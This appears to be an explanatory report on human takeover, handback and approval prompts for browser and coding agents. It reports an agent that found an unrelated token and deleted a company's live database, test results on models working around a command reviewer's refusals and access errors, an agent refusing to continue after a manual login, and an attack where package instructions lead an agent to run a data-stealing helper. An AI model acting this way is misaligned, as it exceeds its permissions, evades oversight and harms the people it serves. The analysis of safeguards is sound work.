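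With this design, Amazon's service enforces the lock, so it doesn't depend on the harness working correctly. However, the lock may not cover every route to the browser. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser adds OS-level interaction capabilities* (2026) announced a second route, through which an agent can click, type and take screenshots of the whole desktop. Agents need this route for print dialogs and alerts that the automation stream can't handle. AWS's *Browser OS action* describes it without mentioning the ENABLED/DISABLED setting. Unless a developer has tested that the setting covers both routes, the harness itself should block calls on the second route during a takeover.

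| Design | What keeps the agent out | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Both may send input | Nothing | All the agent's clicks and keystrokes |
| The agent pauses by convention | The harness stops the agent's loop | Actions already sent, and programs that don't check for the pause |
| The agent's channel is off | The browser service refuses its commands | Commands already delivered, and any route the switch doesn't cover |

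### The click that lands late

An agent chooses each click from a slightly outdated screenshot, which creates a race condition when a person takes over. Suppose the airline's page offers "Log in" and "Continue as guest", and the agent chooses the guest option. The harness queues the click until the page finishes loading. Meanwhile the traveller presses Take Control, opens the login form and starts typing. Two seconds later the queued click lands where the form now has a "Cancel" link and closes the form.

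A harness that checks for a pause only between steps would let a step that has already begun continue after a person takes over. For example, an agent types a surname as a series of key presses, so if the traveller takes over partway through and selects the password field, the remaining letters could end up there.

To prevent this, the harness should take the following steps in order:

1. It records the task as "human in control" and raises the execution version. A plain pause leaves the number alone, but a person in control will probably change the page, which makes every action chosen from the old view out of date.
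2. It disables the agent's channel and waits for confirmation.
3. It discards any input still queued. If it emptied the queue before closing the channel, the agent could refill it.
4. It releases any key or mouse button that the agent was holding. Since a press and a release are separate events, closing the channel between them leaves the button down, and the traveller's first mouse movement could drag something across the page.
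5. It lets her input through and tells her that she has control.

This delays her by a fraction of a second and can't recall a click that reached the browser before the channel closed. If that click was on "Pay", the harness must check whether the payment went through, as it would after a stop, and warn her before she pays again.

Waiting for confirmation matters because the request to disable the channel can fail. According to AWS's *UpdateBrowserStream*, the call returns a conflict error if another request is changing the session. A harness that ignored the error would tell the traveller she was in control while the agent could still click.

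The call also accepts an idempotency key. If the key has been used before, the service ignores the request without reporting an error. That makes retries safe, but a harness that reused the first takeover's key for the second could get a normal response while the agent's channel stayed open. The response includes the stream's current status, so the harness can check whether the request took effect.

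### Who starts the takeover

A person can take over when she sees the agent make a mistake. Feng and colleagues compared how three products let users do this. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had a menu option. Orca, a research browser, lets the user hover over the agent's cursor and take it. Cocoa, a research assistant for scientists, has a switch on each step of the plan that assigns it to the user or the agent. Cocoa's switch suits work that people can divide in advance, but it doesn't help with something unplanned, such as an unexpected login page.

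The browser extension *CowPilot* warns the user before each action (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025). For up to five seconds, it highlights the button or field the agent is about to use and shows the agent's reasoning. The action goes ahead unless the user rejects it. She can then do something else by hand and press Resume to hand control back, as many times as she likes. This can stop a bad click before it happens, but only if she is watching.

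An agent can also ask for help. Bytebot's guide *Takeover Mode* describes an agent with its own desktop that marks its task "needs help" when it can't continue. This turns on takeover automatically and notifies the user, who can also take over at any time by pressing a button. In *ProSoftArena*, the agent must give its reason for asking and say exactly what help it needs, so the person doesn't have to work out why it stopped.

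It is hard to decide how readily an agent should ask the user. Magentic-UI's lead agent has a written instruction to try the other agents first. Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording through informal testing, and point out that no clear signal shows when an interruption is worthwhile. A participant interviewed for *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) wanted "a clearly defined signal" for when a person should step in.

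Both the agent and the person need a way to start a takeover, because an agent that doesn't recognize it is filling in the wrong date won't ask for help, and a person who has left the room won't see the mistake. The person should also be able to take control without going through the model. In ChatGPT's current cloud browser, the user asks for control in the chat and receives a link, so the request seems to depend on the agent reading a message, as Yue's did.

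Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, has a preview feature called "human supervision" that is closer to a confirmation than a takeover. When its agent needs confirmation or information, it can email a named reviewer and display a card in the activity panel. The reviewer types an answer, or "Yes" or "No", and doesn't use the mouse. This means the reviewer can answer from anywhere and doesn't compete with the agent for control of the input. But the reviewer can't close a pop-up by email, or log in except by sending a password as text.

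All of these designs need a rule for when a person doesn't respond or leaves. Copilot Studio stops the run if nobody answers in time. In Skyvern, the task's timer keeps running while the person has control, so a slow login can use up the agent's time. In Bytebot, a task gets stuck in takeover if the user leaves its page without releasing control. AgentCore sessions end after 15 minutes by default.

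Returning control to the agent automatically after a minute without input would be risky, because the traveller may be looking for her phone with a half-completed form on the screen. It would be safer to leave her in control, send her a reminder and warn her before the session expires.

### What the agent sees while the person types

People often take over to enter something private, so it matters whether the harness keeps taking screenshots. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 2025) promised that ChatGPT would not collect or store what a user entered while controlling its browser, on the grounds that the model didn't need passwords and it was safer if it never saw them. The harness took no screenshots during a takeover.

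That product no longer exists, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now refers users to ChatGPT Work, whose agent has a browser in the cloud. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a separate sign-in form for passwords. When the agent reaches a supported login page, it pauses and the form appears. The username and password go straight to the remote browser, where the model can't see them, and ChatGPT doesn't store them. Before the form appears, another model checks the request for signs of phishing. Without that check, a fake airline site could use the agent to get the traveller's password.

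Takeover is still available in the cloud browser when the agent gets stuck, but OpenAI's guide to it doesn't repeat the promise about screenshots. The traveller should use the form for her password and not assume that takeover hides it. The desktop app has its own built-in browser, where the user and ChatGPT see the same page and ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

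During a takeover, Bytebot records the person's clicks, drags and keystrokes in the same format as the agent's actions, with a screenshot of each, because it treats the takeover as a way to teach the agent. It warns users not to enter anything they don't want captured. For logins, it provides a separate Desktop tab, outside any task, where nothing is recorded. This works if the person logs in to the accounts beforehand, but it works badly when a login page appears halfway through a booking.

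Skyvern suggests that users take control to complete logins that need a second factor, such as a code sent to a phone. It automatically records a video of every task, and its guide mentions no exception for takeovers. Anything visible on the screen during a takeover is therefore probably in the video.

| Product | Status | What starts a takeover | What it records meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Withdrawn by September 2026 | The user, or the agent at a login page | No screenshots |
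| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Available on most paid plans in November 2026 | A request in the chat, or the agent when stuck | Passwords in the sign-in form stay hidden from the model; OpenAI's guide gives no rule for takeovers |
| Bytebot | As documented in October 2025 | A button, or the "needs help" status | Every action, with screenshots |
| Skyvern | As documented in October 2026 | A button | Video of the whole task |
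| Copilot Studio | Preview in March 2026 | No takeover; the agent asks a question | A log of the agent's activity |

Some users had trouble taking over the browser after the change at OpenAI. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a July 2026 discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but couldn't hand over the browser for the login. In August, MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reported that on a Mac, the agent sometimes requested a takeover when the interface was frozen or the login panel didn't appear. A simple login worked on an iPhone.

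Even if the agent never sees the traveller's password, it can use her account once she has logged in, including her loyalty points and any saved card. ChatGPT's cloud browser also stays signed in for later tasks until the login expires or the user clears it. The harness's rules on payments therefore matter more after a takeover than before it.

### Handing control back

The handback reverses the takeover, with extra work for the agent:

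1. The traveller releases control. The harness blocks her input before it lets the agent act, because otherwise her last click could land after the agent's first.
2. The agent discards its old view, including screenshots, button positions, references to parts of the page and any action it had planned.
3. It looks again, at a new screenshot, the page's address and the open tabs.
4. It learns what she changed.
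5. It checks that the goal still holds.
6. It chooses its next action from the new view.

Agents get the information for the fourth step in different ways. Skyvern's agent continues from whatever page the person left. Magentic-UI displays a notice asking the user to tell the agent about any changes, which relies on the user remembering them.

When a user rejects one of the agent's actions, CowPilot starts recording which fields, buttons and menus she uses. OpenAI's GPT-4o model then removes irrelevant events and converts the rest into the agent's action types, such as "click" or "type". When the agent resumes, it reads her actions alongside its own. According to *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), Orca also lets users take control of web tasks.

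When an agent regains control, it often can't tell what the person did just by looking at the page. Suppose a traveller removes a suitcase that the agent had added, then continues to the payment page. The agent sees a lower total and no suitcase. If her original request mentioned luggage, the agent may go back and add the suitcase again. A record of her click would show that she removed it deliberately.

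If a person takes over to log in, a complete record of her actions would include her password. CowPilot's entry for typing contains the text typed, and GPT-4o processes the entries, so a version for logins would have to blank out password fields first. The agent only needs a record that she logged in.

The fifth step is to judge what the traveller meant. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* examines when people expect an agent to adopt their edits, when they expect it to carry on independently and when they want to keep part of the job. If the traveller changed the date to Saturday during the takeover, she may have changed her mind, or she may have been comparing prices. The harness can't determine which from the click, but the agent can ask, "You changed the date to Saturday. Should I book Saturday?" before doing anything else.

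In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology company each ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI, and the researchers had to adjust the definition of a correct answer when a participant changed the task. A harness should likewise update its record of the task after a person takes over. If a traveller paid for the ticket herself, the task is complete, and an agent still working towards "book a flight" might buy another.

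### A handback that closed the browser

AWS's *Live view and session replay (console)* describes controls for taking over and releasing an AgentCore session from the live view. In 2026 a developer reported that releasing control could destroy the agent's connection to the browser. The developer was using AWS's managed harness, with its built-in browser tool, on a company login page that emailed a one-time code.

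The person clicked Take Control, logged in, entered the code and clicked Release Control. When the agent resumed, every command failed with an error indicating that the page or browser had closed. Soon after, the service reported that all the sessions were gone, and the login was lost with them.

The developer ruled out a late click from the agent, because the fault appeared under three ways of coordinating the agent and the person, including one in which the agent provably didn't touch the browser while the person had control. The more likely cause is that taking control closed the agent's automation connection and the harness didn't rebuild it afterwards. The developer asked AWS whether the behaviour was intended.

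The workaround was for the person to type the login directly into the live view, which accepts input without the Take Control button. The agent then reconnected and read the current page instead of reusing its reference to the page from before the login. It reached the company's real dashboard, still logged in, and continued.

The second half of the workaround is good handback practice anyway, because a reference to the old page is part of the agent's outdated view. The drawback of the first half is that, without Take Control, the agent's channel stays open while the person types, and only the harness prevents the agent from clicking or looking. When the person is typing a password, this gives up the protection Take Control was meant to provide.

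A developer who writes the harness can also disable the automation stream through the interface, enable it again afterwards and open a new connection. AWS's sample code for connecting to a session reuses the browser's existing window and page if there is one, as a returning agent needs to. The report covers only one setup, so a developer should test a full login and release before relying on either method.

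OpenAI warned that ChatGPT agent might have to restart the run or prompt the user again if it couldn't resume after a takeover. In the forum discussion about ChatGPT Work, a user logged in to a test site by hand, and the agent then refused to continue. It said its controller wasn't allowed to operate pages behind a login, even if the user had logged in manually. A model's account of its own restrictions isn't reliable evidence, but the takeover had changed the page without changing what the harness, or at least the model, treated as permitted. A product that invites people to log in has to update that permission at handback or refuse before they log in.

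### What shared control adds

The best-documented experiment is CowPilot's, though it is small. Huq and colleagues chose 27 tasks from WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites such as shops and forums. Three of the researchers acted as users. They let the agent work alone, then worked with it, and also did the tasks without it.

| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
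|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

People working with GPT-4o stepped in 0.73 times per task on average, typically when the agent repeated a useless action or clicked something obviously wrong. The people took about one step in seven, and together they and the agent finished almost twice as many tasks as the agent did alone. The weaker Llama model saved users more than half of their clicks, but people working with it did worse than people working alone.

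The advantage over a person working alone is less certain. Six percentage points is a difference of fewer than two of the 27 tasks. The users had also built the tool, so they probably knew better than most people when to step in. The step counts also leave out the attention users give the agent. At up to five seconds per suggestion, a user could spend about half a minute per task watching the agent's 6.4 steps, unable to do much else.

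The results for handback are also less encouraging than the 95% figure. The agent took the final step in 52% of tasks, barely more than the 48% it completed alone. Most of the gain seems to have come from tasks that a person finished, so the experiment is better evidence that people can rescue an agent's work than that the agent can resume it afterward. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and current agents would complete more of these tasks without help.

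Piao, Min and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBay*, report even larger gains from a takeover service built at Alibaba Cloud. They tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 against obstacles that commonly block agents. When floating advertisements covered the text it had to read, the agent succeeded 27% of the time alone and 97% when it could ask a person to take over. On CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, its success rate rose from 64% to 95%. When a task needed a password the agent didn't have, it succeeded 100% of the time with a person's help.

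Those figures are weak evidence. Piao and colleagues don't give the number of people or attempts, and in their list of contributions they describe the evaluation as "with hypothetical data". Even if the numbers are real, they can't show how much takeover helps across ordinary work, because the test used only obstacles that people clear easily.

The timing of a takeover may matter as much as the takeover itself. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) trained a model to predict when a user would want to intervene and added it to CowPilot's agent, leaving the agent otherwise unchanged. Users rated the new version, PlowPilot, 36.8% higher on average across six questions. But the comparison used ratings the same users had given CowPilot earlier, so practice or a preference for something new could explain part of the difference. The paper calls the results preliminary, and the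 ratings measure how users felt about working with the agent, not whether it finished more tasks.

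## Which actions should wait for a person's approval?

A takeover usually starts when a person notices a problem, but a confirmation requires the software to detect, before an action runs, that a person should decide. Asking for approval of every click would make an agent slower than doing the job by hand, so designers have to choose which actions wait and what makes them wait.

### What makes an action worth a question

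The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI graded the actions of Operator, its first agent for using a web browser, by the harm they could do to the user or others and by how easily someone could reverse them. Operator had to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. It was supposed to refuse to trade stocks because OpenAI considered this too risky.

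Harm and reversibility account for most of the criteria that designers use:

| Criterion | Example from the traveller's trip | Why she should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Paying for the ticket | A refund may cost a fee or be impossible |
| Messages to others | Telling her friend when to expect her | Nobody can unsend what the friend has read |
| Deletion | Clearing "old" entries from her calendar | The agent may misjudge which entries matter |
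| Credentials and access | Sharing her airline account with a travel agency | The harm comes later, from what others do with the access |
| Legal commitment | Accepting the terms of a car rental | She is bound by terms she hasn't read |

Whether an action can be undone matters for all five. Two tickets at the same price may need different treatment if the airline refunds only one of them. Legal commitment is the easiest to overlook, because clicking "I accept" looks like any other click and the terms are often on another page.

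These criteria apply to one action at a time, so they may not account for the combined effect of several actions. An agent that may spend 20 euros per purchase without asking can spend 200 euros in ten purchases unless the harness keeps a running total.

### Three places to enforce the rule

A developer can train the model to ask for approval. The harness can hold a tool call until the task's record contains an approval, or the outside service can require a second step before it acts on a request. Many European banks do the latter for online card payments by asking the cardholder to approve the payment in the bank's app.

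| Who enforces it | What it can judge well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model | What a click or message means, including actions nobody listed | It misreads the situation, loses the rule or carries on regardless |
| The harness | Whether this call has an approval on record | It doesn't recognise the call as dangerous, or the agent finds another route |
| The service | What the request will do to its own data | One of its routes lacks the second step, or the agent can complete the step itself |

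The service also lacks information about what the person wanted. A bank's app shows the traveller the amount and the airline, so she can stop a payment she never intended, but it won't show her that the ticket is for the wrong Friday.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's database and its backups, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The founder, Crane, posted the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day.

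The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing, it hit a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It looked for a way to get access and found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. It used the token to send one request to delete the volume to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. The volume turned out to hold the live database.

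The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old.

All three kinds of protection were missing or failed. PocketOS had given the agent written rules, and when Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted one that banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover cloud storage. The agent also said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, as it was in Yue's case. But if this explanation is accurate, training the model to ask before touching live data wouldn't have helped, because the model didn't know the data was live.

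Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production environments, meaning live systems. The agent's command was an ordinary web request that contained the operation's name, "volumeDelete", and a long identifier, but no sign that the volume was in production. A rule that looked for familiar dangerous commands would probably have missed it, but a harness could have held every request of that type for approval. Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, so it is unclear whether the guardrails failed or were never on.

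Only Railway could still have stopped the deletion, but it carried out the request at once. Its website delayed such deletions for 48 hours, while its API had no delay and no second step.

### What Railway said and changed

Railway's chief executive first replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but it was documented behaviour. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, a customer asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS case. A Railway employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made on the website.

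Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane confirming this on 27 April and reports that Cursor and Anthropic had made no statement. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab of Railway explained that the company keeps separate off-site copies for disaster recovery. The agent's request had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

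PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane complained that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, limited to one project or one environment, but conceded that Railway's token creation process didn't make this choice obvious. A narrower token could have stopped the agent regardless of the model's reasoning, just as read-only access to mail would have protected Yue's inbox.

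Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the main change, which is that deletions through the programming interface now wait 48 hours too. The company also delays the deletion of backups. Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as an approval by text message.

The delay would have been enough in this accident, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. With a delay, nobody needs to recognise the dangerous request in advance. But a delay doesn't suit every action, since a hotel, for example, can't usefully hold a guest's question for two days.

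A delay before deletion can also have gaps. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab describes Railway's code for delayed deletion, which deleted immediately if the request lacked certain details, such as the user's identity. This safeguard protects people who use the website but may not apply when a program sends a request without those details.

The delay also confused at least one user. In August, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that Railway accepted deletions but the volumes stayed. The volumes were in the 48-hour window, and Railway had emailed a link for restoring them. The user thought the deletions had failed and kept repeating the command. An agent could make the same mistake and then try something more drastic, so the service's reply should state that the deletion is scheduled and when it will happen.

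### How often models ask

OpenAI has published the longest series of tests on whether a trained model asks for confirmation. Before releasing Operator in January 2025, OpenAI tested it without safeguards on 100 prompts like those it expected from users. The model made 13 harmful mistakes. A person could reverse eight of them within minutes, but the other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder on the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut this risk by about 90%.

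OpenAI then tested the finished model on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Operator asked for confirmation with an average recall of 92%, meaning it asked in about 92 of every 100 cases where it should have. This figure doesn't show how often Operator interrupted people unnecessarily, because a model that asked before every click would score 100%.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) continue the series:

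| Published | Model | All risky actions | Payments | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | 92% | not given | not given |
| May 2025 | Operator, on the newer o3 model | 94% | 100% | not given |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The overall score has hardly moved in 18 months, while models have become much better at most other tasks. The test itself may be part of the reason. OpenAI noted that many of ChatGPT agent's apparent misses were scoring errors, so its 91% score was too low. The tests may also have changed, because the 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent gives the two versions of Operator 90.8% and 92.1%, lower than OpenAI had previously reported.

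An agent that scores 98% on payments still makes one payment in fifty without asking first. If that rate held in ordinary use, an agent that bought something every week would fail to ask about once a year. The tests also cover only dangers that someone thought of. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, thezvi worried that the high scores might not carry over to situations nobody knew to look for. Deleting a volume with a token meant for web addresses is a fair example.

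OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a harder test. OpenAI tested models in simulated office software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, and counted outcomes the user hadn't wanted. Every task could be completed safely. The company ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions on when to stop and ask.

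| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy helped GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal, but the model, which scored 98% on payments in July, still made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 7.4% in September's test. Both figures can be right, because a model can reliably ask before an obvious payment and still fail when the screen makes it unclear what the user has agreed to. Astra did much better than Sol without the policy, and adding the policy improved its results only a little. A 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions, in tasks that OpenAI built to cause trouble, is low for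 a model but high for software that spends people's money. The harness should require approval for payments whatever the model's score.

### What a model does after a refusal

A model whose call is refused may try another way to do the same thing. In OpenAI's Codex, a second model can review risky commands and refuse them. The September card describes a test that began just after such a refusal. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command again. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra did not try to get around the refusal in any run.

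Models worked around obstacles outside the harness more often. When the barrier was something like an "access denied" error, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI mostly used low-stakes situations, so few of these workarounds would have hurt anyone. But the PocketOS agent did the same thing when a credential didn't work and it went looking for one that did.

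A harness protects very little if it blocks one command but leaves a powerful token on the disk. Abdelwahab makes a similar point about Railway's own assistant, which holds destructive changes for the user to review. The PocketOS agent did not use that assistant and called the API directly.

### Watch mode

On some websites, any action could be risky, and asking for approval before each one would interrupt the user too often. For these sites, OpenAI built watch mode, which requires the user to stay and supervise. On sites such as email services, Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page, and resumed when they returned. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent turned on watch mode in sensitive contexts, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and kept it on for the rest of the run.

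Watch mode relies on the software recognising a sensitive site, not on the model recognising a dangerous action. But it can detect only whether the user is present, not whether they are paying attention, so a traveller who scrolls now and then while talking to a friend would pass. Requiring the user to be present also removes much of the reason for having an agent. OpenAI said at ChatGPT agent's launch that it might revisit the rule.

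OpenAI trained the models to refuse the riskiest tasks outright, and these refusals also depend on the model's judgement. Operator refused 94% of the high-risk tasks in one test. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of tasks such as transferring money between accounts.

### Every step, the end, or somewhere between

Requiring approval before a payment guards against one irreversible action. Other checks catch ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong date on the second screen of a booking, before the agent builds on them. For these checks, the designer has to decide how often to interrupt the person.

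Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist, proposed in 1999 that software should decide this by expected utility, weighing the expected loss from a wrong action against the burden of interrupting the person. The expected loss is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. If there is a 2% chance that the agent has picked the wrong flight and the mistake would cost 280 euros, the expected loss is 5.60 euros, and most people would rather spend five seconds checking. At a 0.1% chance, the expected loss is 28 cents, and the interruption is barely worth it.

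Horvitz's rule treats one decision at a time, but an agent's steps depend on each other, because a mistake in step two spoils steps three to ten. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) credit Horvitz and extend the idea to whole sequences in *When Should Users Check?*, first circulated in October 2025.

In an initial study, eight people supervised three commercial agents on five tasks, including planning a trip, processing invoices and playing a cooking game. On most tasks the participants checked only at the end, as current agents encourage, and seven of the eight disliked this. Six said that being able to take control at any time didn't help much, because they couldn't tell when to check. In a typical error, the agent's log recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

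People dealt with errors in much the same way whatever the task. Zhou and colleagues call the pattern confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo:

1. The person checks whether the result looks right.
2. If it doesn't, she goes back to the start of the log and reads forward until she finds the first wrong step.
3. She tells the agent what to change.
4. The agent redoes everything from that step on.

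All 40 trials included the check, 35 reached a diagnosis and 33 reached a correction. The exceptions included two people with long experience of the cooking game, who went straight to the important moments, and two invoice trials in which people fixed the file by hand.

The model gives each part of the pattern a time in seconds and each step a probability of success. Under the model's assumptions, an error makes every later step wrong too, and a check that finds no fault shows that all earlier steps are correct. Working backwards from the last step, the program calculates the expected time for each possible next check and keeps the one with the shortest.

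### A worked example

Suppose the traveller's agent has four steps before the payment page: search, choose a fare, enter her details and pick a seat. Each step has a 90% chance of being right. A check takes her 5 seconds, reading one past step takes another 5, and the agent needs 30 seconds to redo a step. For simplicity, this example assumes that a corrected step is right the second time, while the full model allows for further mistakes.

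If she checks only at the end, the check takes 5 seconds. The first step has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that error would take 5 seconds to find and 120 to redo. The chance that the first error came in step two is 9%, and finding and redoing it would take 100 seconds. For step three, the chance is 8.1% and the time is 75 seconds, and for step four they are 7.3% and 50 seconds. Multiplying each chance by its time and adding the results gives 31.2 seconds, so the expected total, including the check, is 36.2 seconds.

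| When she checks | Each step 90% reliable | Each step 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 34.0 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| After steps two and four | 30.2 seconds | 12.1 seconds |
| Only at the end | 36.2 seconds | 8.5 seconds |

With the weaker agent, two checks take less time than either extreme. With the better one, a single check at the end takes the least time, and agents are improving. But if payment were a fifth step, the fastest schedule for a reliable agent would put the only check after the payment, too late to stop it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time, and suggest that future versions add compulsory checks before high-stakes actions. In the flight booking, the timing model can set the optional checks while the harness always stops for approval before the payment.

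### What the experiment found

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and the cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%. The saving was 17.4% for shopping and 7.5% for image editing. Thirty-nine people preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred the single check at the end and two had no preference.

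The experiment probably makes the method look better than it is. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, but at the reliability the researchers assumed, about a third of runs should have had none. Extra checks only waste time on those runs. The assumed reliability, between 87.5% and 93% per step, also reflects agents from 2025 and earlier. And the researchers compared the method only with checking at the end, so the study can't show that the model's schedule beats a simple rule such as checking halfway.

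The effect of checks along the way varied widely around the average, depending on when the agent went wrong. They cut the time needed by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Zhou and colleagues trace many early errors to the user and the agent understanding the goal differently, and suggest that the agent show its plan for approval before it starts.

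People were poor judges of when to check the agent's work. Several thought filling a shopping cart was too trivial to supervise, then were annoyed when the agent got it wrong, as it often did. Answering one question right after the flight search ("Friday, direct, leaving at 10:40?") would take the traveller five seconds, even if she thinks the search is too trivial to check. If she found a wrong date only on the payment page, the agent would have to start again.

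## Do people catch a dangerous action when asked to approve it?

A confirmation prompt protects the user only if they read it and refuse when something is wrong. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 people each had one clearly dangerous command to refuse, and 910 approved it.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which Anthropic hired professional testers through a research company. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where Claude Code asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing harmful ran if they approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

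Anthropic also put the same commands to auto mode, a setting in Claude Code where a second model, the classifier, decides whether an action may run. The published totals give the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

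Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode's classifier missed, so combining their refusals with the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue. Some of the drop may instead come from testers who approve everything quickly, since they also get through more prompts.

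Figures from ordinary use are consistent with this. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic compares it with how users respond to Claude's plans, 39% of which they reject. But people reject plans much more often because they want the work done differently than because the plan is dangerous.

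Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from users who had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

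This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who work on live systems may be more likely to keep manual approval on. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety system flags each kind of session.

### How far the experiment carries over

Anthropic paid for the study and used it to justify a change to its own product, though an outside company recorded the answers. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad command wouldn't have harmed them. Developers might read more carefully when their own database is at risk. People are usually more careful when they know they're being evaluated, but that knowledge may also have led the testers to assume the environment was safe.

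These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate of the share of dangerous actions developers catch at work, but the classifier would probably still catch more. Even if developers caught three times as many on their own projects, they would catch less than half of what the classifier caught.

However, the test may have suited the classifier. It compares a command with what the user asked for, and a command inserted into the session by someone else is unrelated to the task. An agent's own mistakes are harder to spot because they usually come from trying to complete the task, as when the PocketOS agent deleted a volume to fix a credential problem.

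Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's article, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. He pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands and asked for more independent confirmation. He also described an attack that he didn't think any version of auto mode could stop. In this attack, a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper steals the user's data. The command looks like routine preparation, and the harm is in the helper's code.

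### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes three routes that a tool call can take in auto mode:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that match the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode ignores broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
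2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead too, because the user can review and reverse them with version control.
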